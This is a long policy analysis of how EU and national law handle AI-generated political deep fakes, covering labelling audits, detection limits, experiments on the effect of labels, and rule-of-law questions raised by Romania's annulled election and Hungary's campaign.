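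The conditions are strict. France's Constitutional Council held that the claim must be clearly false and clearly likely to distort the vote, and that opinions, parody and mere exaggeration are not covered. The claim must also be spread deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means. The foreign contractor's network of fake accounts fits these conditions well, but a video that spreads naturally from the campaign team's own account may not.

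The first request, made in May 2019, failed. Two left-wing politicians asked the court to make Twitter remove a post in which the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said that protesters had attacked a Paris hospital. The judge found the post exaggerated but not wholly unfounded, since protesters had entered the hospital grounds, and saw no sign of artificial mass distribution. The procedure does not cover municipal elections, so when fake news sites targeted candidates for mayor of Paris in 2026, those candidates could not use it.

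A candidate can also rely on ordinary criminal law. According to the European Commission's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), France punishes publishing AI-generated images or words of a person without that person's consent, unless it is obvious or expressly stated that they are artificial. A clear label therefore removes criminal liability under that provision, although France has a separate offence for sexual deepfakes. An older French electoral offence punishes people who use false news to divert votes or persuade voters to abstain.

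### A right to one's own likeness in Denmark and Cyprus

Denmark's right to one's own likeness was still a bill in the latest reports. The government had planned to introduce it on 1 July 2026 but missed that date. According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, presented a new bill on 8 October and hoped it would take effect at the start of 2027. She mentioned a video made from one of her own photographs, in which she appeared to speak, and hundreds of false posts about Greenland that misused the politician Karsten Hønge.

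The earlier draft would have changed copyright law so that people could object to realistic imitations of their appearance or voice. European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the protection would have lasted until 50 years after death, and that the draft was intended to let people use the Digital Services Act's removal procedures. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* notes that the remedies were court-ordered removal and damages rather than criminal penalties.

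The draft exempted satire, parody and criticism of those in power, unless the imitation was misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*, a parliamentary question, raised the concern of the think tank Justitia that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". It also asked whether the government had documented any deep fake that threatened Danish democracy. Justitia's objection is serious, because a comedian cannot judge in advance whether a court will treat a joke as satire or as dangerous misinformation. Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and would leave it to the courts.

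Cyprus moved faster, and its parliament adopted a similar right in March 2026, two months before the country's parliamentary election, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*. The Cypriot law uses the AI Act's definition of a deep fake, which the withdrawal video meets. The Danish draft would have let a candidate demand the removal of even a realistic fake labelled "made with AI", because its exceptions depended on whether the video was satire or criticism, not on whether viewers knew that AI had made it.

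## Are the labelling rules followed, and do labels help voters?

Platforms label more AI-generated content than they did in 2025, but in the latest audit only a third of the deep fakes about sensitive public topics carried a platform label. Labels make people less likely to believe a false image. However, fakes still influence many people who know they are fake, and labels also lower belief in true claims illustrated with AI.

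### How many deep fakes carry a label?

Rijsbosch and colleagues carried out the most detailed audit since the AI Act's labelling duties began. In late August 2026 they collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They searched for 15 words connected with public debate, elections, security or fundamental rights, such as "migrants", "war" and "politician", and for five words about AI, such as "deepfake". Three of the researchers then examined 500 posts by hand, applying the Commission's criteria for deep fakes from the standpoint of a viewer with weak digital skills.

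They classed 75 of the 500 posts as deep fakes. Of these, 43 came from searches for the risk-related words, and platforms had labelled 14 of the 43 (33 per cent). Posts found through the AI words carried labels much more often, perhaps because people who tag a video "madewithai" aren't trying to hide how it was made. The deep fakes included invented war footage and many depictions of politicians, and those with a visible view count had a median of 160,000 views. Some labels were also easy to miss. On Instagram, 40 per cent of the AI labels in the full collection appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open.

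The 33 per cent figure is rough because it is based on only 43 cases, and the true rate for such posts could plausibly lie between about 20 and 48 per cent. Deciding what counts as a deep fake was also difficult. When two coders judged the same post separately, they agreed 84 per cent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.68. Researchers with a detailed codebook disagreed about one post in six, so content moderators and party press officers will disagree too. The coders also required clear visual signs of AI, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. In five posts where they found no such signs, the platform had applied an AI label.

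The audit does not show whether the AI Act is working. The researchers collected the posts, some of which dated from 2023, less than a month after deployers had to start labelling and more than three months before providers of existing generators had to mark their output. The audit counted platforms' labels, and many of the people who posted the deep fakes were probably private individuals with no duty to label anything. No published study appears to have measured how often the parties, companies and news sites that must label their deep fakes do so.

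Trends are hard to establish because earlier audits used different methods. In June 2025, AI Forensics examined the top search results for common hashtags. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that about half of the AI-generated posts on TikTok carried a label, and under a quarter did on Instagram. That count covered all AI content, including obvious cartoons, and accepted an AI hashtag in the caption as a label. The closest equivalent in the 2026 audit is that 58 per cent of AI-generated and computer-rendered posts across four platforms had a platform label or a visible notice in the picture. This suggests progress, although a fifth of the 2026 sample came from searches for AI words, which raises the rate.

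The clearest change is that TikTok now applies more of the labels itself. In August 2025, AI Forensics studied TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI videos and found that TikTok had labelled about 1 per cent of their posts. A year later, creators had applied only 37 per cent of the AI labels that Rijsbosch's team found on TikTok. Automatic labels matter more for elections than creators' labels do, because a person who wants to deceive voters will not label their own content.

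### Do platforms recognise AI content when they receive it?

Another way to test platforms is to upload material known to be AI-generated and check whether they label it. The online publication Indicator did this in October 2025 with 516 posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten tools to four platforms and checked for labels a day later.

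| Platform | Labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | Labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67 per cent each | Not tested |

In September the platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 per cent. The rise in Instagram's labelling rate from 14 to 82 per cent may be partly real, but the two tests used different generators, and 17 files from one account are too few to prove it. Indicator found that even the device used for the upload affected the result.

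These tests were easy because Rijsbosch's team asked each tool to generate a person walking down a street and uploaded the files unaltered, and 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable signs of AI. TikTok still missed both OpenAI files, and YouTube missed the videos from OpenAI, Grok and Kling. A campaign team that wanted its withdrawal video to pass as genuine would at least try to remove the signs, so the rate for deliberate deception is probably lower than 61 per cent.

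When the researchers downloaded their posts again, they found that the platforms had also removed most of the original signals, apart from those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still read. Only TikTok consistently added a new signal to record its own label. If a supporter downloads the withdrawal video from X and posts it on YouTube, YouTube may therefore have less evidence of the video's origin than X had.

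### Do campaigns disclose their use of AI?

Ninety per cent of the AI election content that the University of Amsterdam's tracker recorded before the Dutch local elections of March 2026 had no label. The EU labelling duty began five months later, and most of those posts would not necessarily break the law even today, because much of the content may not have met the definition of a deep fake.

The largest study of disclosure comes from the United States, where about half the states have laws on deceptive AI content in elections. Gueorguieva and colleagues collected websites, emails and X posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025, and used detection software to estimate how much of the material was AI-generated. The amount rose, and campaigns often did not disclose it. Candidates in states with laws on deceptive AI content used slightly less AI in federal races, but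 the researchers found no difference in state and local races.

This does not show that disclosure laws fail, because the American laws mostly cover "materially deceptive" content, while the study measured all AI content, including routine text on a candidate's website. A law could stop every forged video without changing that total. The study also found that challengers used more AI than incumbents, so a broad labelling duty would fall more heavily on challengers. If labels make voters suspicious, that is a reason to keep the duty narrow.

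### Why do marks and detectors fail?

Software can look for metadata, an invisible watermark or statistical traces of AI, and each method fails in different circumstances.

Metadata stays with an exact copy of the file but is lost if someone films the screen or posts the file on a platform that removes it. Software must also check the right metadata field. According to IPTC, a body that sets technical standards for news media, Meta's generator records AI origin in a particular field of the photo metadata. In Indicator's March test, Instagram recognised some of these images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

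An invisible watermark can survive compression and screenshots, but heavy editing or running the content through another generator may destroy it. Reading it usually requires a detector built for that watermark. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from 13 AI companies, found them for six and fooled all but one.

A detection classifier can work without the cooperation of whoever built the generator. Its developers train it on many genuine and synthetic examples until it can recognise statistical differences between them, and it then estimates how likely a new video is to be synthetic. It is therefore the only one of these methods that could detect videos from a foreign contractor who built an unmarked generator. But compression can blur the traces it relies on, and it may perform badly on videos from a generator released after its training.

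Classifiers also flag some genuine videos as deep fakes, and when most videos are genuine, these errors can outnumber the correct warnings. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 political videos are deep fakes, and that a classifier catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the genuine ones. It will flag 90 deep fakes and 198 genuine videos, so more than two thirds of its warnings will be wrong.

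Wrongly labelling a genuine political video as a deep fake can make viewers less likely to believe it, which would help a corrupt politician. Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a real, unedited recording in which an actor, playing a local official, admitted taking a bribe. Without a warning, 90 per cent judged the official guilty because of the recording. Among those falsely warned that it was a deep fake, the share was 66 per cent. A similar test with a social media influencer's confession produced a much smaller drop, from 83 to 79 per cent. The groups contained only about 40 to 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

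YouTube partly guards against wrong labels by letting creators remove those applied by its internal detection system, but not those based on more reliable signals such as signed metadata. The option to remove labels protects a journalist whose footage the system wrongly labels as AI-generated, but it also lets a dishonest campaign remove a correct label. During an election, a person should therefore check disputed labels on widely viewed political videos.

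### Do labels reduce belief?

Most experiments on images find that labels help modestly. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-generated images that had circulated online. Some people saw the posts with labels and others saw them without. Labels lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A shift of 0.25 would move someone in the middle of the unlabelled group down to about the 40th percentile.

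Labels had less effect on what people said they would do. Overall, participants were slightly less willing to share labelled posts, but a label stating only that AI had made the image hardly changed their willingness to share or like it. People share posts for many reasons besides believing them. For example, a supporter of the rival party might forward the withdrawal video because it is funny.

A German experiment produced a similar result. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts, mostly political, half of them with AI-made or AI-altered images. A label lowered people's belief that the pictured event had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations. The participants were 31 years old on average and most had a degree, so the result may not hold for older voters.

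Labelling political messages as AI-generated does not seem to make their arguments less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 1,601 Americans using messages about public policy, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. According to *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026), the messages moved opinions by almost 10 points, whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the labels.

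It makes sense that labels affect images and arguments differently. A photograph is no longer evidence that something happened if a machine invented it, whereas a reason for paying student athletes is equally good or bad whether a person or a machine wrote it. Telling voters that a canvasser is an AI chatbot will therefore probably not stop it from changing their minds. The notice is still useful because people may want to know what they are talking to.

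### Can a fake influence people who know it is fake?

Deep fakes often keep some of their influence even after viewers are clearly warned. In experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky, participants watched a faked confession, either by an official to bribery or by a vegan influencer to eating meat. Some first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second bribery experiment, 86 per cent of unwarned participants judged the official guilty because of the video, compared with 47 per cent of those who had read that warning. For the influencer, the share fell from 88 to 56 per cent.

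Among people who had seen a warning and said they knew the video was fake, about half (45 to 54 per cent) in each of the three experiments still relied on it to reach a guilty verdict. In the bribery experiments, only 10 to 12 per cent did so after watching a version with the incriminating words covered by noise.

This may be partly because the official and the influencer were invented characters. Participants may have treated the fake as part of the story, just as cinema audiences accept that a murderer in a film is guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The experiments were also small, with 673 participants in all.

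Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found similar results with much larger groups in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in the United Kingdom read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deep fake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning made viewers less sure of his guilt, but they still thought him more likely to be guilty than people who had never seen the video did. Combining the warning with a voice-over saying that the witness had fraud convictions removed only about half of the video's effect. Real labels may be less effective, because the warning in these experiments was on screen for at least five seconds before the video began.

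One theory is that false information lingers because a correction leaves a gap in people's understanding of what happened. Participants learned that the accusation was unreliable, but not who had driven the car, so the politician remained the only suspect. If this is right, the withdrawal video should be easier to correct than an accusation, because the fact that the candidate is still standing fills the gap completely. Neither team tested a claim of this kind. Damage to a reputation is harder to undo. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which fact-checks failed to fully restore support for the politicians shown.

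### What happens to belief in everything else?

A voter who sees the label "AI-generated" may conclude that the accompanying claim is false, although the label describes only the image's origin. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Each participant judged true and false posts, some with AI images and some with ordinary photographs. Labels reduced belief in false claims shown with AI images, as intended, but also in true ones.

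*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same loss of belief in true claims in two experiments on political news posts, with 11,044 participants. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found that labelling a news article made it seem less accurate to a representative sample of 3,861 people in the United Kingdom (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects*). A small organisation that illustrates a correct post about polling hours with an AI picture may therefore lose readers' trust by labelling the picture.

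Labelling can also cause the opposite error, because people who expect platforms to label AI content may take a missing label as a sign that a post is genuine. In the German experiment, people who had seen some labels rated unlabelled images as slightly more authentic. Pawelczyk and colleagues put this increase at 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a fifth of the 0.091 drop that a label caused. The increase was statistically clear only for genuine photographs, where more trust is welcome.

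On those figures, average belief in deep fakes falls once platforms label more than about 17 per cent of them, even if unlabelled ones gain the full 0.019. At the 33 per cent that Rijsbosch's team found, labelling would do more good than harm on this measure. This rough estimate assumes that people react on a real platform as they did in the survey. It also leaves out deception without AI, which matters because Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that false posts with ordinary photographs gained credibility when other posts carried AI labels. Even a labelling system that worked perfectly would therefore make an old photograph of a riot with a false date more credible.

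Lin and Zhang showed 433 people short texts about science and found that disclosing the use of AI made correct ones less credible. According to The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*, disclosure also made false ones more believable. The larger experiments with images found the opposite effect for false claims, so this result is a reason to test labels on text separately, but only a weak reason to abandon labels.

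### What should a label tell people?

The AI Act requires a process label, which tells people how the content was made. A harm label, such as "misleading" or "false", warns them about the content's effect or accuracy. Software can add process labels within seconds when marks survive, but a forged resignation and an AI picture of a sunny tram stop get the same label.

Evidence is mixed on whether it works better to label content as AI-generated or as misleading. In their first experiment, Wittenberg and colleagues found that the label "manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, and "AI-generated" by only 0.14. In the second, a label saying both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. The German experiment found no difference between "AI-generated" and "misleading", but the smaller text under "misleading" also mentioned AI, so the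 experiment did not cleanly separate the two messages.

Harm labels have a political drawback that these experiments did not measure. A platform that marks a party's video as misleading takes a position in the campaign, and the party will publicly point this out. Harm labels also take longer to apply, because someone has to check the claim.

If every item made with AI were labelled, voters could in theory infer that unlabelled items were made without it. Platforms cannot label every item, since they miss many files that carry intact marks. Even if they could, honest users of AI would lose credibility, and voters might stop noticing a label that appeared on every second post. Tech Policy Press argues that labels should instead reflect whether a change matters to the audience. That aim is sensible, but it again raises the question of who decides what matters.

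An alternative to labelling AI-generated content is to certify authentic material. A camera or news organisation attaches a signed record to genuine footage, and the platform displays it. YouTube already shows "captured with a camera" when the metadata supports this. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking experiment in which a "verified" label on true headlines countered the extra trust that unlabelled headlines had gained. Certification would help broadcasters and candidates most, because they can afford the equipment and want people to know who they are. A witness who films police violence on an old phone might have no certificate, and viewers could wrongly treat the footage as suspect. Voters could also be misled by certified footage shown out of context, such as a genuine recording of a candidate leaving last year's race that is shared during this year's.

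The best-supported label for the withdrawal video combines a process label with a specific correction: "AI-generated. This candidate is still standing." The first part follows from the AI Act and the second comes from the election authority's list, so the platform does not have to settle a political dispute. The combination resembles the label that worked best in Wittenberg's experiments, and it supplies the fact that a bare warning leaves out. Researchers could test it with invented candidates before the 2027 elections, measuring both whether people believe the video and whether they still intend to vote for the person shown.

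## What limits does the rule of law set on the EU, on governments and on courts?

Under the rule of law, public bodies may act against AI-generated political content only if they have clear legal power to do so and independent courts can review their actions. The EU has a reasonable legal basis for most of its rules, but some are vague, and its guidelines are hard to challenge. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election without showing publicly that manipulation could have changed the result. EU law is weakest when the deceptive content comes from a ruling party that also controls the national regulator.

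### What the rule of law requires

Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union names the rule of law as a founding value but does not define it. Regulation 2020/2092 defines the rule of law and allows the EU to withhold money from a member state whose breaches of it threaten the EU budget. Five of the principles in that definition matter most here.

| Principle | What it requires | Where it matters for political content |
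|---|---|---|
| Legality | Public bodies use only powers that a properly adopted law gives them | The EU's power to regulate campaigns |
| Legal certainty | People can find out in advance what the rules are | Terms such as "civic discourse" |
| No arbitrary power | Officials decide on legal grounds and give reasons | Informal requests to platforms |
| Independent courts | Anyone affected can get an impartial ruling | Annulling an election |
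| Equality before the law | The same rules apply to government and opposition | Deep fakes from ruling parties |

A measure can be proportionate and still fail these tests. Suppose a minister phones a platform and persuades it to delete the withdrawal video. Deleting it may be justified, but if no law gave her that power and she issued no written order, nobody can appeal against what she did.

### Does the EU have the power to regulate political content?

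The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it in the Treaties, and these do not include running national elections. *The Role of the European Union in Protecting Democracy through Legislation* (Coli, 2026) points out that Article 2 cannot serve as the legal basis for a law either. The Digital Services Act and the Media Freedom Act therefore rest on Article 114, the internal-market power. The AI Act and the political advertising regulation rest on both Article 114 and the EU's power over personal data.

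Critics think this goes beyond what Article 114 allows. A law under that article must remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. In 2000, the Court of Justice annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising because much of it, including the ban on advertising on ashtrays and parasols, did neither. The preamble to the political advertising regulation refers repeatedly to fair elections and foreign interference, which suggests that trade was not the legislators' main concern. Hungary has asked the Court of Justice to annul the Media Freedom Act, and the case was still pending in January 2026, according to the civil liberties group Liberties (2026).

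Coli replies that an internal-market law may also pursue other aims, as long as it actually improves the market. Platforms, advertising agencies and media companies sell services across borders, and different national rules make that harder. She adds that ordinary legislation has a democratic advantage because national ministers and the European Parliament must both agree to it.

The reply is convincing for platforms and advertising, where countries had begun to write their own rules. It is less convincing for the Media Freedom Act's rules on how governments appoint the heads of public broadcasters, which have less to do with trade. The EU can use Article 114 to regulate the generator, the platform and the advertiser behind the withdrawal video, but hardly to make a candidate's lie an election offence or to decide when a national vote is void.

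### The European Democracy Shield

The *European Democracy Shield*, which the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published on 12 November 2025, is a policy plan and creates no legal duties. It accepts that organising elections is "the competence of the Member States" and focuses on helping them cooperate. Quaritsch (2025), a researcher at the Jacques Delors Centre, counts about 50 action points, most of them promises of voluntary coordination and guidance.

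| Promise | Progress |
|---|---|
| European Centre for Democratic Resilience, to share warnings and expertise | Started on 24 February 2026; all 27 member states take part |
| Platform for researchers, fact-checkers and civil society | Pilot since 29 September 2026; applications open until 17 January 2027 |
| Guidance on using AI in elections | Work began in April 2026; still unpublished at the end of September |
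| Protocol for major incidents under the Digital Services Act | Still in preparation in November 2026 |

The centre has mostly held meetings and trained officials, according to the events listed on the European Commission's page *European Centre for Democratic Resilience*. *Digital platforms called to chip in on EU pledges on AI usage* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the guidance on AI should lead to voluntary commitments by political actors. On 30 September, the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, was still announcing the guidance as a future initiative (Cuomo, 2026, *Democrazia, McGrath*). A voluntary pledge may restrain a party that cares about its reputation, but will do little to restrain the campaign team in the running example.

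Quaritsch sees a "clear mismatch" between the Commission's rhetoric and these small measures, though she thinks they can usefully add to existing law. Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's committee on the Shield, said the Shield showed "a certain timidity" (Euronews's *European Commission unveils its big plan to save democracy* (2025)). Her committee called for binding tools and stronger sanctions in June 2026, and Parliament adopted the committee's report on 15 September by 420 votes to 220, with 26 abstentions (Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania* (2026)).

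Other critics think the EU already interferes too much. *The managed ballot*, by MCC Brussels, a think tank with close links to Hungary's former ruling party, claims that EU bodies, platform rules and campaign groups together influence national elections beyond what the Treaties allow. EBU Spotlight's *Viral claim European Democratic Shield can void national elections incorrect* explains that the Shield has no mechanism for cancelling elections, contrary to stronger claims on social media. The Shield is weak partly because the Commission respected the limits of its powers. If Parliament wants a centre that can give orders during a campaign, it will have to find a legal basis for one.

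### Vague duties and private judges

Very large platforms must reduce risks to "civic discourse", but the Digital Services Act does not define the phrase. It could cover a network of fake accounts, a slanted recommendation system or a very angry debate. Legislators had reason to leave it undefined, since a fixed list of harms would soon be out of date. Large platforms also have lawyers to interpret the phrase, and can ask a court to review any fine. The uncertainty is harder to justify to a user whose lawful post loses its audience because a company guessed at what the phrase meant.

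The Commission's election guidelines make the duty more concrete. They also restrain the Commission, which must normally follow its own published guidelines or explain why it does not. But platforms must justify any departure from the guidelines, which gives them much of the practical effect of a rule. They are also difficult to challenge. In 2018, the Court of Justice refused to review a Commission recommendation on online gambling because it was not binding. A platform can contest a later decision against it, but a user may never receive a decision that mentions the guidelines.

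In *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission also gave the public only 13 days to comment on guidelines that will affect campaigns in 27 countries. Parliament has no vote on the final text. If the guidelines will work like rules, the Commission should at least allow longer consultations and publish its reasons for rejecting major objections.

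Platforms then apply these rules to individual posts without a judge. Coli warns of the "privatisation of censorship", because companies decide questions that deeply affect freedom of expression. She regrets that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a post but not when they refuse to act on a report. The candidate may therefore be told that the withdrawal video will stay online, but not why.

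A court could not review every post, and most users would not want to wait for a ruling. A more practical safeguard is to let users see when an authority intervenes. When an authority wants a particular political post removed, it should send the platform a written order that names its legal basis, and the platform should pass the order on to the user, who could then appeal against it.

Coli welcomes the Commission's power to enforce the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms. But she warns that the Commission is a political body as well as an administrative one, so domestic or geopolitical pressure could influence whether it enforces the Act. She cites other scholars' proposals to reconsider the Commission's role or make its enforcement work more independent, drawing on the experience of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and OLAF, its anti-fraud office.

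### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had declared no campaign spending, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.9 per cent of the vote. Elena Lasconi, a liberal, came second with 19.2 per cent, and the Social Democratic prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, narrowly missed the run-off. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December.

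Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis released intelligence documents about the campaign. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks before the vote, influencers who promoted Georgescu without disclosing that their posts were paid political content, and one TikTok user who had paid influencers $381,000. They also reported more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. The documents compared these methods with Russian operations elsewhere but offered little public proof that Russia had directed this one.

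On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun to vote in the run-off, the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the whole election. The judges acted on their own initiative and held no hearing at which Georgescu could contest the evidence. They found that he had broken campaign finance rules and gained an unfair advantage by exploiting platforms' algorithms, and that voters had been misled about who was behind his promotion.

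The court also blamed the "non-transparent" use of artificial intelligence, but it did not identify any deep fakes or explain which AI systems it meant. Nothing in the published evidence depended on generative AI. Paid influencers and coordinated accounts can promote genuine videos just as well, and the AI most clearly involved was TikTok's recommendation system. Romania is therefore a poor example of deep fakes overturning an election, although people often cite it as one.

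Later that month, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax officials had found that money from the National Liberal Party, which was then in government, had funded one of the TikTok campaigns that helped Georgescu. The party denied that it had meant to promote him.

Georgescu lost in the Romanian courts and at the European Court of Human Rights. In March 2025, the electoral bureau barred him from the repeat election. The Constitutional Court upheld that decision, partly because of the conduct that had led it to annul the first vote. No criminal court had convicted him. In April, an appeal court in Ploiești declared the annulment invalid, but Romania's High Court overturned that ruling the next day. In September 2025, prosecutors sent Georgescu to trial, accusing him of involvement in a plan to overturn the constitutional order. He denies the accusation.

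The repeat election took place in May 2025. George Simion, another far-right candidate, won the first round with about 41 per cent, but Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won the run-off with 53.6 per cent. Simion then asked the Constitutional Court to annul this election too, alleging interference by France and Moldova, and the judges unanimously refused.

### When may a court annul an election?

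The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published an urgent report in January 2025 on when courts may annul elections. It concluded that a court may do so only in exceptional circumstances, as a last resort, and when irregularities could have influenced the outcome. It also concluded that the law should clearly regulate any power to act without a complaint. In its view, the court must establish the facts and publish its reasons, and should not rely solely on secret intelligence, because the parties and the public cannot check it. The Venice Commission accepted that manipulation on social media can be serious enough to justify annulment, but warned that it is particularly hard to prove. It did not judge the facts of the Romanian case.

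Romania's ruling met some of these conditions better than others. Undeclared campaign financing was already illegal, and the judges published a short explanation. But they relied heavily on intelligence summaries that nobody had tested in court. A statute allowed them to annul an election for fraud that changed which candidates reached the run-off, but only if someone applied within three days of the vote. That deadline had passed, so they relied directly on their general constitutional duty to supervise presidential elections.

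The largest gap is that the ruling did not estimate how many votes the manipulation had moved. Georgescu received about 2.12 million votes and Ciolacu, in third place, about 1.77 million. Georgescu would have missed the run-off if he had received roughly 350,000 fewer votes, or if half that number of his voters had chosen Ciolacu instead. Viginum, France's agency against foreign digital interference, studied the campaign and wrote that a candidate's online over-representation is "obviously not sufficient to explain a vote in their favour". Joron (2026), a member of the European Parliament for France's far-right National Rally, quotes this line in *Macron calls on Brussels to extend censorship to lock down 2027* to argue against the annulment, but the point holds whatever her politics.

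Annulment cancels millions of valid votes, so it should require stronger evidence than a decision to warn the public or investigate a platform. Defenders of the annulment can answer that no court could measure the effect of manipulation exactly, and that requiring certainty would reward the most sophisticated manipulators. In *Bradshaw*, the Strasbourg judges accepted that proof of an effect may be impossible, but that case concerned measures to protect voters in future.

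A workable standard would require clear proof of unlawful conduct, which the affected candidates can contest, and a real probability that the conduct changed who won or who reached the run-off. A court could assess that probability from evidence about reach, timing and the margin of victory, without counting every deceived voter. Annulment might be justified if the withdrawal video reached 300,000 people three days before the vote and the candidate lost by 500 votes, but it would not be if she lost by ten percentage points, however dishonest the video was.

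A low standard for cancelling a vote would also give foreign states a new way to attack elections. A state that disliked the likely winner could flood the campaign with crude fakes in that candidate's favour and wait for a court to cancel the vote. Losing candidates would have a reason to look for suspicious accounts after every close result. Simion's failed application shows why a court's reasons matter. His supporters could accept the refusal more easily if the court had set out a clear test in the first case and applied the same one to him.

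### What if the government makes the deep fake?

In Hungary's 2026 campaign, the governing party itself spread falsehoods, although the state is usually seen as protecting voters from them. Fidesz, which had governed for 16 years, used AI-generated videos and an invented party programme against Péter Magyar's Tisza party. In autumn 2025, Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's political director, posted an AI-generated video in which Magyar appeared to support pension cuts. Magyar said he would file a criminal complaint.

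The law treats parties and public bodies differently when they publish such content. A ruling party has the same freedom of expression as its rivals, but a ministry has no comparable right, and the Venice Commission's electoral standards require public authorities to stay neutral during campaigns. If a ministry paid for the withdrawal video with public money, the main objection would be that it had used state resources against an opponent. Labelling the video as AI-generated would not resolve that objection.

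The AI Act still requires both the party and the ministry to label a deep fake, but it lets each member state decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a ministry may face no fine at all. National authorities must act independently and without bias. However, an authority whose leaders owe their jobs to the ruling party may ignore complaints against that party and quickly pursue the opposition, in which case a strict law gives the government another way to act against its opponents.

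Before Fidesz lost power, Liberties reported that the Hungarian government directly controlled the editorial line of public media and the media regulator's decisions, and rewarded friendly outlets with state advertising. Hungary also created a Sovereignty Protection Office in December 2023 to investigate foreign influence. In February 2026, an Advocate General advised the Court of Justice in a non-binding opinion that the law behind this office breached the Charter and the EU's free-movement rules (Agence Europe's *Hungarian legislation on protection of national sovereignty infringes EU law*). The case matters beyond Hungary because any government can describe its critics as agents of foreign manipulation.

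The Commission can partly make up for a captured regulator because it supervises very large platforms itself. It could examine whether Facebook or TikTok had reduced the risks from a governing party's deep fakes, but it cannot fine the party for leaving out a label. The candidate would have to rely on national courts, if they were still independent.

Voters may be the quickest check on a government, as they were in Hungary, but they are not a sufficient safeguard. A government with more control of the media or the courts might have won the election.

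### Can Article 2 stop a government?

The Commission can bring an infringement action against a member state that breaks EU law. If the state loses and does not comply, the Commission can return to court to seek financial penalties. Telex's *Law establishing Sovereignty Protection Office violates EU law* (2026) explains that the EU can deduct unpaid penalties from the subsidies it owes the country. Until recently, these actions always relied on rules more specific than Article 2.

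On 21 April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Commission v Hungary* (C-769/22) on a 2021 law that restricted content portraying homosexuality or gender reassignment, including on television and in advertising. Hungary had presented the law as child protection. The Court found breaches of the rules on services, several Charter rights and the GDPR. According to its *Values of the European Union* (2026), it also found a separate breach of Article 2 for the first time in an action against a member state. It held that the law was a "coordinated series of discriminatory measures" that violated people's rights in a manifest and particularly serious way, and that Hungary could not defend it by pointing to its national identity.

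The judgment developed from earlier cases. SIEPS, a Swedish research institute, recounts that in 2018 the Court of Justice read Article 2 together with a Treaty rule on effective judicial protection. The Court later held that countries may not lower their protection of EU values after joining the Union (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Some lawyers remain uneasy about the latest step. *The Never-Ending Story of European Values* (Martín Rodríguez, 2026) examines the constitutional problems of treating Article 2 as an independent standard of review. The concern is understandable, because words such as "democracy" and "pluralism" leave judges a lot of room for interpretation.

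The 2026 ruling makes it easier to imagine a case against a government that systematically corrupts elections. An infringement action requires conduct by the state, so a single deep fake from a ruling party would not be enough. The Commission would have a better case if ministries produced deceptive videos, public broadcasters spread them and the regulator punished only the opposition. Coli notes that EU law has given the value of democracy much less detail than the rule of law, so the judges would have to develop the law further. The 2026 ruling, by contrast, rested on dignity, equality and human rights, which the Charter already spells out.

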